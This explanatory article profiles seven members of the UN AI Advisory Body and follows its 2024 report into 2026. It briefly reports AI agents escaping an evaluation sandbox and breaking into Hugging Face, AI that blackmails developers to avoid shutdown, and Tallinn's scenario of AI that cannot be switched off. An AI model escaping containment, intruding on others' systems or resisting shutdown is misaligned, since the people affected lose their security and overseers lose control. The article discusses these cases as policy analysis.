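# Seven members of the UN AI Advisory Body from civil society, philanthropy, religion and commentary

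## The Advisory Body, its report and the seven members

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) was a group of 39 people who advised António Guterres on how governments should govern AI together. It worked from October 2023 to September 2024 and set out its conclusions in a final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Its members included ministers, company executives, professors and seven people from civil society, philanthropy, religion and public commentary: Jaan Tallinn, Abeba Birhane, Ian Bremmer, Nighat Dad, Vilas Dhar, Paolo Benanti and Rahaf Harfoush. All seven have also spoken about AI in their own names, so readers can compare their views with the report. How much this comparison can prove depends on how the group worked and what its members agreed to when they lent their names to the report.

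### How Guterres set up the body

Guterres proposed an advisory body in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. He announced its members on 26 October 2023 at a press conference in New York. Under the body's terms of reference, he selected them based on nominations from member states and a public call for candidates. According to the UN, there were more than 2,000 nominations. He chose 39 people from 33 countries, with women outnumbering men by one. Guterres told reporters in Davos in January 2024 that half the members were from the global North and half from the global South.

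Members served in a personal capacity. Dhar did not speak for his foundation, nor did the Microsoft and OpenAI executives speak for their companies.

The terms of reference, reprinted as an annex to the final report, provided for 38 members and a "member Secretary". That place seems to have gone to Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, whose office housed the small secretariat. The money came from donors, not the UN's regular budget. Guterres wanted an analysis of the options for international governance by the end of 2023 and a second report by 31 August 2024. The second "may provide detailed recommendations on the functions, form, and timelines" for a new international AI agency. The members considered such an agency but decided not to recommend one for the time being.

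Other clauses in the terms of reference narrowed the task by requiring members to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect current UN structures and the prerogatives of nations, regions and industry. Any member who wanted a strong new authority over AI companies therefore started at a disadvantage.

### The seven and their colleagues

The positions in the table come from the UN's announcement, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023). The fields are based on the biographies in the UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

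| Member | Position at appointment | Field | Role in the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn (Estonia) | Co-founder, Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Software engineering, investment, funding of work on existential risk | Member |
| Abeba Birhane (Ethiopia) | Senior Advisor in AI Accountability, Mozilla Foundation | Cognitive science, audits of training datasets | Member |
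| Ian Bremmer (United States) | President and founder, Eurasia Group | Political science, political risk | Co-rapporteur |
| Nighat Dad (Pakistan) | Executive Director, Digital Rights Foundation | Online speech, privacy, gender-based violence online | Member |
| Vilas Dhar (United States) | President, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | Philanthropy, technology and equity | Member |
| Paolo Benanti (Italy) | Franciscan friar, lecturer at the Pontifical Gregorian University | Moral theology, ethics of technology | Member |
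| Rahaf Harfoush (France) | Digital anthropologist | Digital culture | Member |

Of the seven, only Bremmer held an office. He was one of two rapporteurs, who draw the group's discussions together into its report. The other was Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament who was then international policy director at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI at the time of her appointment, and James Manyika, a senior vice president of Google-Alphabet.

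Many members besides the seven held no government post. Those from companies included Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Mira Murati of OpenAI, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Nazneen Rajani, then at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. The academics included Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, Virginia Dignum of Umeå University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Other members from civil society included Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the Indian technology think tank iSPIRT, and the Egyptian lawyer Mohamed Farahat.

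The categories also overlap. Birhane held an adjunct post at Trinity College Dublin, Benanti taught at a university, and Tallinn had been an investor director of the AI company DeepMind. "Civil society, philanthropy, religion and commentary" describes the fields the seven mainly worked in when they joined, and they were never a formal bloc within the body.

### From interim report to final report

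The first report appeared on 21 December 2023, less than two months after the announcement. Manyika said at the Davos press encounter, according to the UN transcript, that by one count the members had held about 400 meetings in that time. They had split into working groups, with one on opportunities, one on challenges and risks, and several on governance.

As the UN (2023) summarised the interim report, the members offered five guiding principles, among them that AI governance should serve the public interest and rest on international law. They also listed seven functions that some institution should perform, from scanning for new risks to developing binding rules on accountability. They deliberately set out these functions before proposing any institution. Schaake recalled in Davos that some members had wanted to name a model at once because they feared nobody would otherwise care about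 the report. She had argued for modesty, since after about six weeks of meetings the group could hardly claim to know how to govern AI globally.

When a journalist asked what else the members had disagreed about, Manyika mentioned a difference between North and South, with many members from the South optimistic about AI but worried about being excluded from it. He also described an early debate over whether to start from long-term risks or from "the issues in front of us right now", which he said did not last very long. It may have lasted longer than he suggested, since a co-chair presenting a group's work to the press has reason to play down its disagreements, and both sides of this one had advocates among the seven.

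The Advisory Body spent the first half of 2024 consulting. Anyone could comment on the interim report until 31 March. The Advisory Body also held "deep dives", expert sessions on single subjects, with more than 500 participants. It counted 18 of these, but its own annex lists 19, on 15 subjects, held between 29 March and 24 May. Three were on peace and security, and one was "faith-based". The Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. The Envoy's office surveyed 348 experts about AI's risks in the Risk Global Pulse Check, and around 120 experts answered a companion survey about AI's opportunities.

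The full membership met in person three times, in New York, Geneva and Singapore, and held over a hundred discussions online. In January Manyika had also mentioned a meeting in Africa, probably in Kenya, but the final report lists no plenary there. According to the UN, the report took under three months to produce. It came out on 19 September 2024.

### What "majority consensus" allows a reader to infer

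In a note at the front of the final report, the Advisory Body calls the text a "majority consensus" and says it does not expect any member to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings and recommendations, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". They also state that the report's wording does not imply endorsement by the organisations they work for.

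The final list of members includes all seven, so it is fair to suppose that Tallinn and Dad, for example, found the report acceptable as a whole. We can infer very little about their views on any particular paragraph, because the report doesn't attribute passages to individual members and its annexes contain no record of votes or dissents. The text would be the same whether a member had fought for a sentence or accepted it for the sake of the rest.

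Omissions are even weaker evidence. If the report leaves out a proposal that a member has championed elsewhere, the majority may have rejected it, the member may never have raised it, or the member may have thought it fell outside the terms of reference.

Even close agreement between a member's views and the report doesn't show that the member put an idea there, including when the member published the idea in 2022 and it appeared in the report in 2024. Hundreds of outside experts took part in the deep dives, and there were hundreds of written submissions, so most ideas could have reached the report in several ways. The members themselves wrote that the report "has many authors".

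Bremmer is a partial exception because, as co-rapporteur, he worked on the whole document and is more likely than the other six to have influenced its shape and wording. But he shared the work with Schaake, and the text still had to satisfy a majority of 39 people, so a reader cannot attribute a given line to him.

### The seven recommendations

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations:

1. An international scientific panel on AI, to report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks.
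2. A policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year, between governments and other interested parties.
3. An AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems.
4. A capacity development network of UN-affiliated centres, to share training, computing power and data.
5. A global fund for AI, to help countries that cannot otherwise obtain those resources.
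6. A global AI data framework, with common definitions and principles for the data used to train AI models.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

By December 2026 the panel and the dialogue were operating, and the UN had an office that did much of what the seventh recommendation describes. The capacity network had just started, and the other three recommendations had not reached that stage.

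**The scientific panel.** Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI "the direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation. According to the panel's website, governments formally committed to creating it in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement they adopted at a UN summit only days after the Advisory Body's final report came out. They can hardly have taken the idea from that report alone, but they had had the interim report, which called for regular assessments of AI, for nine months. The General Assembly created the panel by resolution on 26 August 2025. On 12 February 2026, it appointed the 40 members for three years from more than 2,600 candidates.

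UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* lists all the panel's members, who include none of the seven and none of their 32 colleagues on the Advisory Body. The panel's findings are therefore not evidence of what the seven think. The only personal link is Gill, whose office coordinates the panel's secretariat but does not direct its scientific work.

The panel, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, has worked quickly. It released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, with a central warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and expects to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) followed in September and announced a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems.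 The brief is close to the "ad hoc reports on emerging issues" that the Advisory Body had asked for. The panel's remit covers only non-military AI.

**The policy dialogue.** The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first working session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The next is due in New York in May 2027. The Advisory Body wanted the dialogue to meet more often, twice a year, with one meeting weighted towards opportunities and the other towards risks.

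The General Assembly established the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (UN ODET) on 1 January 2025, with Gill as its head. It is the focal point for digital technology across the UN system, so its remit is wider than that of the AI office proposed in the seventh recommendation, but it performs that office's main task of supporting the panel.

**The capacity network.** The Shanghai government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) reports that representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed a cooperation framework in Geneva on 5 July 2026, after nearly two years of preparation. Saudi Arabia and Kenya had started the initiative, and Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) traces it to the Advisory Body's recommendations. The framework is a first step, since the recommendation also calls for the centres to give researchers access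 to computing power and training data, which is much more expensive.

In a February 2026 speech published by the UN, Guterres called for a global fund with a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. According to the UN, the fund was still a proposal by September, with a report asking the General Assembly to take steps towards creating it.

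**Standards and data.** Neither the standards exchange nor the data framework appears to have been created. Some of the exchange's intended work was still undone in late November 2026, when Guterres asked the Security Council for common methods of evaluating and verifying AI's risks, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted countries to use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on these methods. A day earlier, in Barbados, he had gone further than any of the seven recommendations by urging member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks within a year and to place it under credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

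## Extinction risk and present harm: Tallinn and Birhane

Judging by what they have said elsewhere, Jaan Tallinn and Abeba Birhane stood near opposite ends of the debate over whether to start from long-term risks or present problems, though Manyika did not tell reporters which members took which side. Tallinn fears that AI could kill everyone within years. Birhane thinks such talk helps the companies that build AI, at the expense of people AI systems already harm.

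### Tallinn's argument

Tallinn studied theoretical physics and helped to build the file-sharing program Kazaa and then Skype, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jaan Tallinn*. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that he was sceptical about the dangers of AI until March 2009, when he spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. Tallinn later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

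In December 2026 he told Laura Kuenssberg of the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if humans did not keep AI under control, as Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reported. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI speeds up the making of better AI.
2. AI eventually stops needing people, who then lose control of it.
3. People die out in a world that no longer runs for their benefit.
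4. Governments should therefore halt the training of new models, while existing ones stay in use.

He had given a fuller account in April 2026, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. AI coding agents already write some of the software that companies use to train the next generation of models, and engineers use AI to design the chips that run it. Tallinn said that a process grows exponentially when it feeds back into its own speed, as an epidemic does. He called the coding example simple and "not fully correct". It leaves out the steps that AI can't yet speed up, such as building data centres. Tallinn mentioned that the war in Iran had disrupted energy supplies and plans for data centres in the Middle East. But he thinks an AI might eventually improve itself inside a data centre, without waiting for new chips.

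To explain how people could lose control of AI, Tallinn asks listeners to picture an AI company that automates one job after another, until it replaces its chief executive and goes on developing AI without people. Nobody has to plan this, since competition rewards each step. To those who would simply switch AI off, he says that people can do so today only because it cannot yet build and maintain its own infrastructure. Once it can, he told Hsu, switching it off would be more like trying to switch off COVID.

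The step from losing control to extinction is the weakest. Tallinn suggests that an economy serving AI would have little use for farming or health care, so data centres would outbid farms for land and people might starve. He also points to the species that humans have wiped out. He won't offer a detailed scenario, because each added detail makes a scenario less likely. That reasoning is sound, but it leaves the premise resting mostly on analogy. Someone could accept that people will lose control and still expect them to survive in some reduced condition. This would still count as an existential risk, since the term also covers a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

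Tallinn is less certain than the headlines suggest. He told Hsu that the danger was probably years away rather than decades, but that he wasn't 90% sure of any of his claims about timing. He also said that humanity would be "80% doomed or something" in a hypothetical world where he stopped working on the problem. He prefers not to give an estimate for the actual world, for fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

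The measures Tallinn proposes have become stricter. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in frontier AI development, and Tallinn told Semafor that governments should cap the computing power used to train new models. In 2025 the institute said that nobody should build superintelligence without broad scientific and public support. By December 2026 he wanted governments to halt training until better safeguards were developed, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026). He sees little use in one company stopping alone, because the others would continue, so he wants an international agreement that includes China.

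Such an agreement would have to define training. Companies first teach a model to predict text and then improve its skills by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Dina reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that a cap on the first stage alone would push companies towards more of the second, which may be riskier. Tallinn's blanket halt avoids this problem but is much harder to get governments to accept.

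In 2025 Tallinn also took the argument back to the UN as one of nine members of a panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. A council of former presidents of the General Assembly convened the panel, which included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The panel warned that AGI could emerge within the decade, according to *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (Di Berardo, 2025). It asked for a special session of the General Assembly, an observatory to give early warnings, a certification system, a framework convention with red lines, and a study of whether to create a UN agency.

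The former presidents said they set up the panel because existing efforts, including the Advisory Body's recommendations, had focused on narrower forms of AI (quoted in dw2, 2025, *Governance of the transition to AGI*). The panel's list of dangers was broader than Tallinn's usual one. Alongside loss of control, it included mass unemployment, loss of privacy and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries, which are much closer to Birhane's concerns.

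### The investor's conflict of interest

Tallinn is also a major investor in Anthropic, which gives his critics a reason to question his motives. According to Dina, the BBC noted the common suspicions that big developers ask for rules to protect their lead and that frightening predictions are a form of advertising. The size of Tallinn's stake is unclear. Hsu gave him an AI's estimate of about $10 billion, with the warning that it could be totally wrong, and Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected it.

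Tallinn defends his investments as a way to gain influence. He put more than $100 million into over 100 startups and led Anthropic's $124 million first major funding round. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor in 2023. He told Hsu that he had turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because it would be a conflict of interest and get in the way of his work with the Future of Life Institute. He still exercised some influence by arguing for Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher he trusted, to join the board instead.

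Tallinn was worried about AI more than a decade before Anthropic existed, so his shares in the company can't have caused that worry. They could still influence which remedy he favours. A halt that left existing models on sale would keep Anthropic near the front of the market. On the other hand, investors in AI companies are paying largely for models that don't exist yet, so a long halt could cost him a fortune.

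A more damaging charge is that Tallinn's money sped up the race he wants to stop, and he partly concedes this. In 2023 he said that backing Anthropic was also "proliferation" and that his original plan had failed. In 2026 he told Hsu that much technical safety research had ended up helping companies build more capable models.

### Birhane's case

Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, argues that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI harms now, such as those whom software wrongly flags as criminals. She also argues that it flatters companies by treating their products as almost all-powerful.

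She made a related argument with Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), where they called the idea of giving rights to machines a "smoke screen". In their view, speculation about future machines can help companies escape legal responsibility for the surveillance, environmental damage and injustice their systems cause today.

Most of her work documents those harms. In 2025 she, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and other researchers published *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* in Nature. They examined computer-vision papers and the patents that cited them. Most of these documents concerned methods for identifying human bodies and body parts. Five times as many papers were cited in surveillance patents in the 2010s as in the 1990s. A patent doesn't prove that anyone built or used the technology, but the study suggests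 that ordinary research in the field often contributes to surveillance.

### An audit of two datasets

Birhane is best known for auditing the contents of datasets used to train AI models. In 2020, her audit with Vinay Prabhu led the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to withdraw a widely used collection of 80 million small images, whose labels included racist slurs.

In a later audit, *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and three colleagues tested what happens when a dataset grows. LAION, a German non-profit, had collected links to web images and their captions, and developers used these collections to train image generators. LAION-400M held about 400 million image-caption pairs, and LAION-2B about two billion.

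The researchers ran captions from both through pysentimiento, a program that scores how hateful, targeted or aggressive a text is. They then worked out a "Hate Content Rate":

Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions scoring above a set threshold ÷ captions examined)

The rate of hateful captions rose by nearly 12% in relative terms, so the bigger collection did not dilute the bad material. The larger dataset also had at least five times as many captions, which implies roughly six times as many hateful ones. The team also found that filtering out unsafe images left some hateful text behind, because a harmless image can have a hateful caption.

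A companion paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023), tested models trained on the two datasets by having them classify photographs of faces as "human being" or one of seven offensive labels. The model trained on the larger dataset was half as likely as the other to classify a face as "human being". It linked Black women's faces with "criminal" twice as often as the other model, and Black men's faces five times as often.

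The comparison is limited because the hate detector was trained on tweets, which read differently from image captions, and because LAION used slightly different filters for the two collections, so size was not the only difference between them. Two datasets are also too few to establish a general law, though they are enough to show that a bigger dataset need not be cleaner.

The datasets no longer exist in the form that Birhane's team examined. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the larger collection that included LAION-2B, contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION took its datasets offline and in August 2024 released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. This addressed the illegal images but did little about the hateful captions.

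### The keynote in Geneva

In July 2025 Birhane gave a keynote at AI for Good, a summit in Geneva run by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. She spoke about "technosolutionism", the habit of treating social problems as if technology could fix them.

By her account, the organisers asked her shortly before the talk to remove references to Palestine and Israel from her slides and to replace "genocide" with "war crimes". She gave an edited version and then made the dispute public. In response to the general charge of censorship, the ITU told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that all speakers were welcome to share their personal views on the role of technology in society. Its reply did not address the specific edits she described.

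The sensitive material in this dispute concerned a war and the technology used in it, and nobody was trying to make room for talk of extinction. The episode still gives some support to a modest version of Birhane's case. An intergovernmental conference can comfortably host a warning that AI might one day kill everyone because giving it doesn't require accusing any government, whereas a speaker on present harm often has to say who is responsible.

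### Does one risk crowd out the other?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

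This is good evidence against the claim as it applies to public opinion. It is much weaker evidence about grants or ministers' time, which really are limited. A foundation that spends a million dollars on preventing extinction can't spend the same million on dataset audits, and Birhane's complaint is most plausible for limited resources like these.

In Europe at least, years of warnings about extinction did not stop lawmakers from acting on present harm first. The European Union has banned social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work and in schools. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out that all of the EU's bans concern how people use AI, not how capable a system may be.

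Both kinds of work are also small compared with the AI industry. Tallinn told Hsu that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and under $1 billion on safety. These are rough guesses, but if they are close, auditors and extinction researchers are competing for very little money. Birhane and her colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from 2008 to 2019 for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022) and found that only 1% discussed possible negative effects, so researchers were neglecting harm well before extinction became a mainstream topic.

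Tallinn accepts that other AI problems need attention, but he doesn't believe that solving them will prevent extinction. He rejects the tactic of campaigning on issues such as jobs in the hope that this will also slow AI down. He told Hsu that people should "just say what you're actually worried about".

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supported Tallinn's claim that restraints which depend on AI's limitations won't last. It didn't show that AI can sustain itself, since the agents still depended on infrastructure that people owned and ran. The incident complicates Birhane's case by making loss of control harder to dismiss as fantasy. But it was also a present harm with an identifiable company behind it, and according to The Next Web, 15 state attorneys general demanded that evidence be preserved, which is the kind of accountability she asks for.

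The two still differ over the remedy. Tallinn's moratorium would leave every existing model in use, so it would not help someone rejected by a biased hiring system or tracked by a camera network. Birhane's audits and legal accountability would help that person, but they would not by themselves stop a company from training a model it can't control.

### What the final report did with the dispute

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI mentioned extinction once in its summary. Its members reported that in their consultations they had met people who expected "boundless goods" from AI and others who feared division, unemployment "and even extinction". A footnote cited the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They wrote that they did not know which future was more likely and would focus on near-term opportunities and risks,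 "based on science and grounded in fact".

This wording treats extinction as one of two extremes and implies that the facts lie elsewhere, which is unfavorable to Tallinn's side. He still let his name appear under the "majority consensus". He may have been reassured by another passage, where the members wrote that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict how it will evolve, since his worry about control starts from much the same observation.

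To organise the risks, the members chose a vulnerability-based approach, which sorts them by who or what could be harmed. They called a complete list of AI's risks for all time "a fool's errand". Asking who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable would be more useful, they argued, and they used children as an example. Their own scheme has four headings:

- individuals, with risks such as manipulation, surveillance and the loss of human autonomy
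- politics and society, including discrimination, security and trust in elections
- the economy, including concentrated power and dependence on others' technology
- the environment, chiefly the consumption of energy, water and minerals

Much of this matches Birhane's concerns, down to the word "technosolutionism", which appears under the economy, but that doesn't show that she wrote any of it. The approach suits her way of thinking because it directs attention to people who are worse protected than others. Extinction fits it poorly because asking who is most vulnerable doesn't help much if everyone would die, and the scheme has no heading for humanity as a whole.

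The members also had survey evidence for their focus. In the Risk Global Pulse Check of May 2024, the 348 experts rated their concern that various harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published these results, among others:

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
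| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions between AI systems | 38% |

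When asked who was most likely to suffer, 46 of the 188 survey respondents who gave a meaningful answer named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities. At least two answered "everyone".

The low figure for autonomous actions gives Tallinn's critics little support. None of the questions was about extinction, and an expert who expected disaster in 2030 could truthfully report little concern about the next 18 months. That period ended in November 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the incident doesn't prove the experts wrong. The organisers drew up the invitation list from the networks of the Advisory Body and the Envoy's office, and invited further experts to improve the balance. The sample was broad but may have leaned towards people who already shared the members' outlook.

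Two years later, in September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, addressed both concerns in a speech to the Human Rights Council. He said that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, and also raised its effects on employment, democracy and the environment. According to the transcript of Türk (2026), in *HRC63*, he described AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, as "too powerful". He called for agreed red lines and independent verification.

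Türk said that he shared the concerns of "industry insiders", whose motives Birhane distrusts. But he also complained that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI and that delay benefited only the technology companies and those around them. He cited reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the month before, and joined calls to ban weapons that can kill without human involvement. The Human Rights Council cannot bind states, so his speech created no new obligations, but it shows that someone can warn of extinction and hold companies to account for present harm at the same time.

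## Who should govern AI: Bremmer, Dad and Dhar

A halt to training and a legal duty to audit datasets both need somebody with the power to enforce them. Ian Bremmer, Nighat Dad and Vilas Dhar have each worked on who that should be. Bremmer thinks that technology companies have become powers in their own right and that states must therefore make the rules with them. Dad focuses on the people rule-makers overlook, above all women in the global South who face abuse online. Dhar wants public and charitable money to fund AI built outside the companies.

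### Companies as powers in their own right

Bremmer has argued since 2021 that the world is becoming "technopolar". In a 2025 essay that The Living Library excerpted, he described this as an order in which a few large technology companies rival states for influence and hold a form of sovereignty over digital space.

He had already applied the idea to AI with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the company Inflection AI. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI power paradox*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, argued that AI develops so fast that governing it keeps getting harder. It also moves power from governments to the few firms that understand the technology. They proposed five principles for any system of rules:

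- **Precaution.** Governments should prevent harm before it happens, and developers should have to show that their systems are safe.
- **Agility.** Institutions should be able to correct course as AI changes.
- **Inclusion.** Companies should attend summits and sign agreements, and scientists, trade unions and civil society should also take part.
- **Impermeability.** The rules should cover every country and the whole supply chain, from chips to users, because one dangerous model could do harm everywhere.
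- **Targeting.** Different risks need different tools, from voluntary guidance to strict enforcement.

They would build at least three institutions on these principles. A scientific body would assess AI for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. A second arrangement would manage the rivalry between the United States and China, with a third party monitoring chips and data centres. The third, a "Geotechnology Stability Board", would respond to crises and could order an extremely dangerous model removed from the internet. It would follow the example of the Financial Stability Board, through which finance officials watch for threats to the world's financial system.

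Impermeability is the hardest of these to achieve. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves stressed that AI models are easy to copy and that smaller ones run on cheap hardware. When a technology spreads this easily, a system that fails if one country stays out would require more cooperation than governments have managed on most other dangers.

The first institution closely resembles the scientific panel in the final report. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also cited the IPCC and the Financial Stability Board as models to learn from. Bremmer was co-rapporteur, but the resemblance doesn't show that he supplied the idea. The final report differs from the essay on the other two institutions. It recommends no arrangement for US–Chinese rivalry and no body that could take a model down. Companies would join the policy dialogue and the standards exchange, but the members did not propose that they sign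 agreements alongside states.

### Bremmer's view darkens

Eurasia Group, the consultancy Bremmer founded, ranks the world's top ten political risks every January. "Ungoverned AI" came fourth in 2024. In Eurasia Group's *AI unbound* (2025), published less than four months after the UN body's final report, AI fell to eighth place, although the analysts did not think it had become safer. They counted the UN's work among the notable initiatives of 2024 but said such efforts would not keep pace with the technology without strong support from governments and companies.

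AI was eighth again a year later, for a different reason. Eurasia Group's *AI eats its users* (2026) predicted that AI companies under pressure to earn money would copy social media's business models and damage society faster than social media had. The analysts still thought investors expected too much too soon, since only about 10% of US firms were using AI to produce goods and services. Bremmer and his colleague Cliff Kupchan wrote in the same set of forecasts that the AI boom had "next to no governance, alignment, or coordination" (quoted in Axios' *Ian Bremmer*, 2026).

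By the summer Bremmer was more worried about control. On 31 August, according to GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), he discussed the OpenAI agents that had escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and broken into Hugging Face. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington for a slowdown. Bremmer said he was more and more persuaded by their case, but warned that a slowdown might not happen. In 2023 he and Suleyman had said that Washington and Beijing saw a pause as "foolish unilateral disarmament". His sympathy for the employees brings him closer to Tallinn, but he is no more hopeful about the two governments than he was then.

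His comments on them in 2026 were bleak. In February he saw "literally zero trust" between the two countries on AI, as GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer* (2026) reported from the Munich Security Conference. In July he argued that rules from Washington alone would not work, because start-ups were already using cheaper Chinese models. By late September he thought the two countries were heading for confrontation, according to GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026). The second institution in his scheme depends on their cooperation, so it looks further away than when he proposed it.

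### Would a seat at the table let companies write the rules?

The obvious objection to Bremmer's scheme is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve it instead of the public. AI companies know more about their systems than any government does, and taking part in the negotiations would let them use that advantage.

Bremmer and Suleyman anticipated this in *The AI power paradox*. They wrote that states should always keep a final veto, that some decisions should be for governments alone, and that regulators need direct access to important models. They also argued that rules made without the companies would fail, because governments neither understand nor control AI. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives this last argument some support. It describes AI laboratories as indispensable partners for states because they hold most of the knowledge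 about new models.

A veto protects the public only if governments are willing to use it. On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority that could receive reports or impose penalties. Donald Trump also signed it, so the state endorsed self-regulation.

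That pledge is far from what Bremmer proposed, since it has no outside inspectors and no role for other countries. Two months earlier, he had said that oversight "can't just be the tech companies" or the US government, according to GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026). But the pledge also shows a weakness in his reply, which relies on states and companies having different interests. He had seen this problem himself, as GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* introduces his 2025 follow-up essay, whose subtitle warns of a "frightening fusion" of technological and state power. If the two fuse, a state's veto over its own companies does little to restrain them, and the check has to come from other states or from outside government.

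Bremmer also has ties to the AI industry. Suleyman ran an AI company when he and Bremmer wrote the essay, and later moved to Microsoft. GZERO Media, which belongs to Eurasia Group, runs an event series in partnership with Microsoft. At one of those events, in Abu Dhabi, Bremmer said that the power of AI's eventual winners was "kind of why you need the UN", as GZERO Media (2025) reported. None of this shows that Microsoft shaped his views, and he has often criticised AI companies, but he is not a detached judge of whether they should help govern AI.

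### Dad and the people missing from the room

Dad, a Pakistani lawyer, founded the Digital Rights Foundation in 2012. Its helpline for online harassment opened in December 2016 and had taken about 20,000 complaints by the end of 2024. More than 3,000 of them came in that year, over half from women. Callers report threats, blackmail and intimate images shared without their consent. The complaints show a steady demand for help that neither the platforms nor the police were meeting, but they can't be used to measure how common such abuse is in Pakistan, because they come only from people who know of the helpline and dare to call.

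Since 2020 Dad has also sat on the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, about what users may post. Two cases from 2024 illustrate her concern. Both involved AI-generated nude images of famous women, one resembling an American and the other an Indian. Meta had put the American image in a database that its systems use to find and remove copies. When a user reported the Indian image, Meta closed the report automatically because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours. It removed the image only after the board took up the case.

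Meta said it had used news coverage to identify the American image as abusive, and that there had been no such coverage of the Indian one. The same written rule had therefore protected only the American woman. Women who aren't famous would rarely have any press coverage. The board decides collectively, so the ruling isn't a statement of Dad's own views, but it supports her argument that companies and governments need to involve people who know where a rule will fail.

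The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI made a similar argument about countries. Its members looked at seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that 118 countries were party to none of them. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, ministerial statements from the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, and the declarations from the summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

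| UN regional group | Countries party to none of the seven | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
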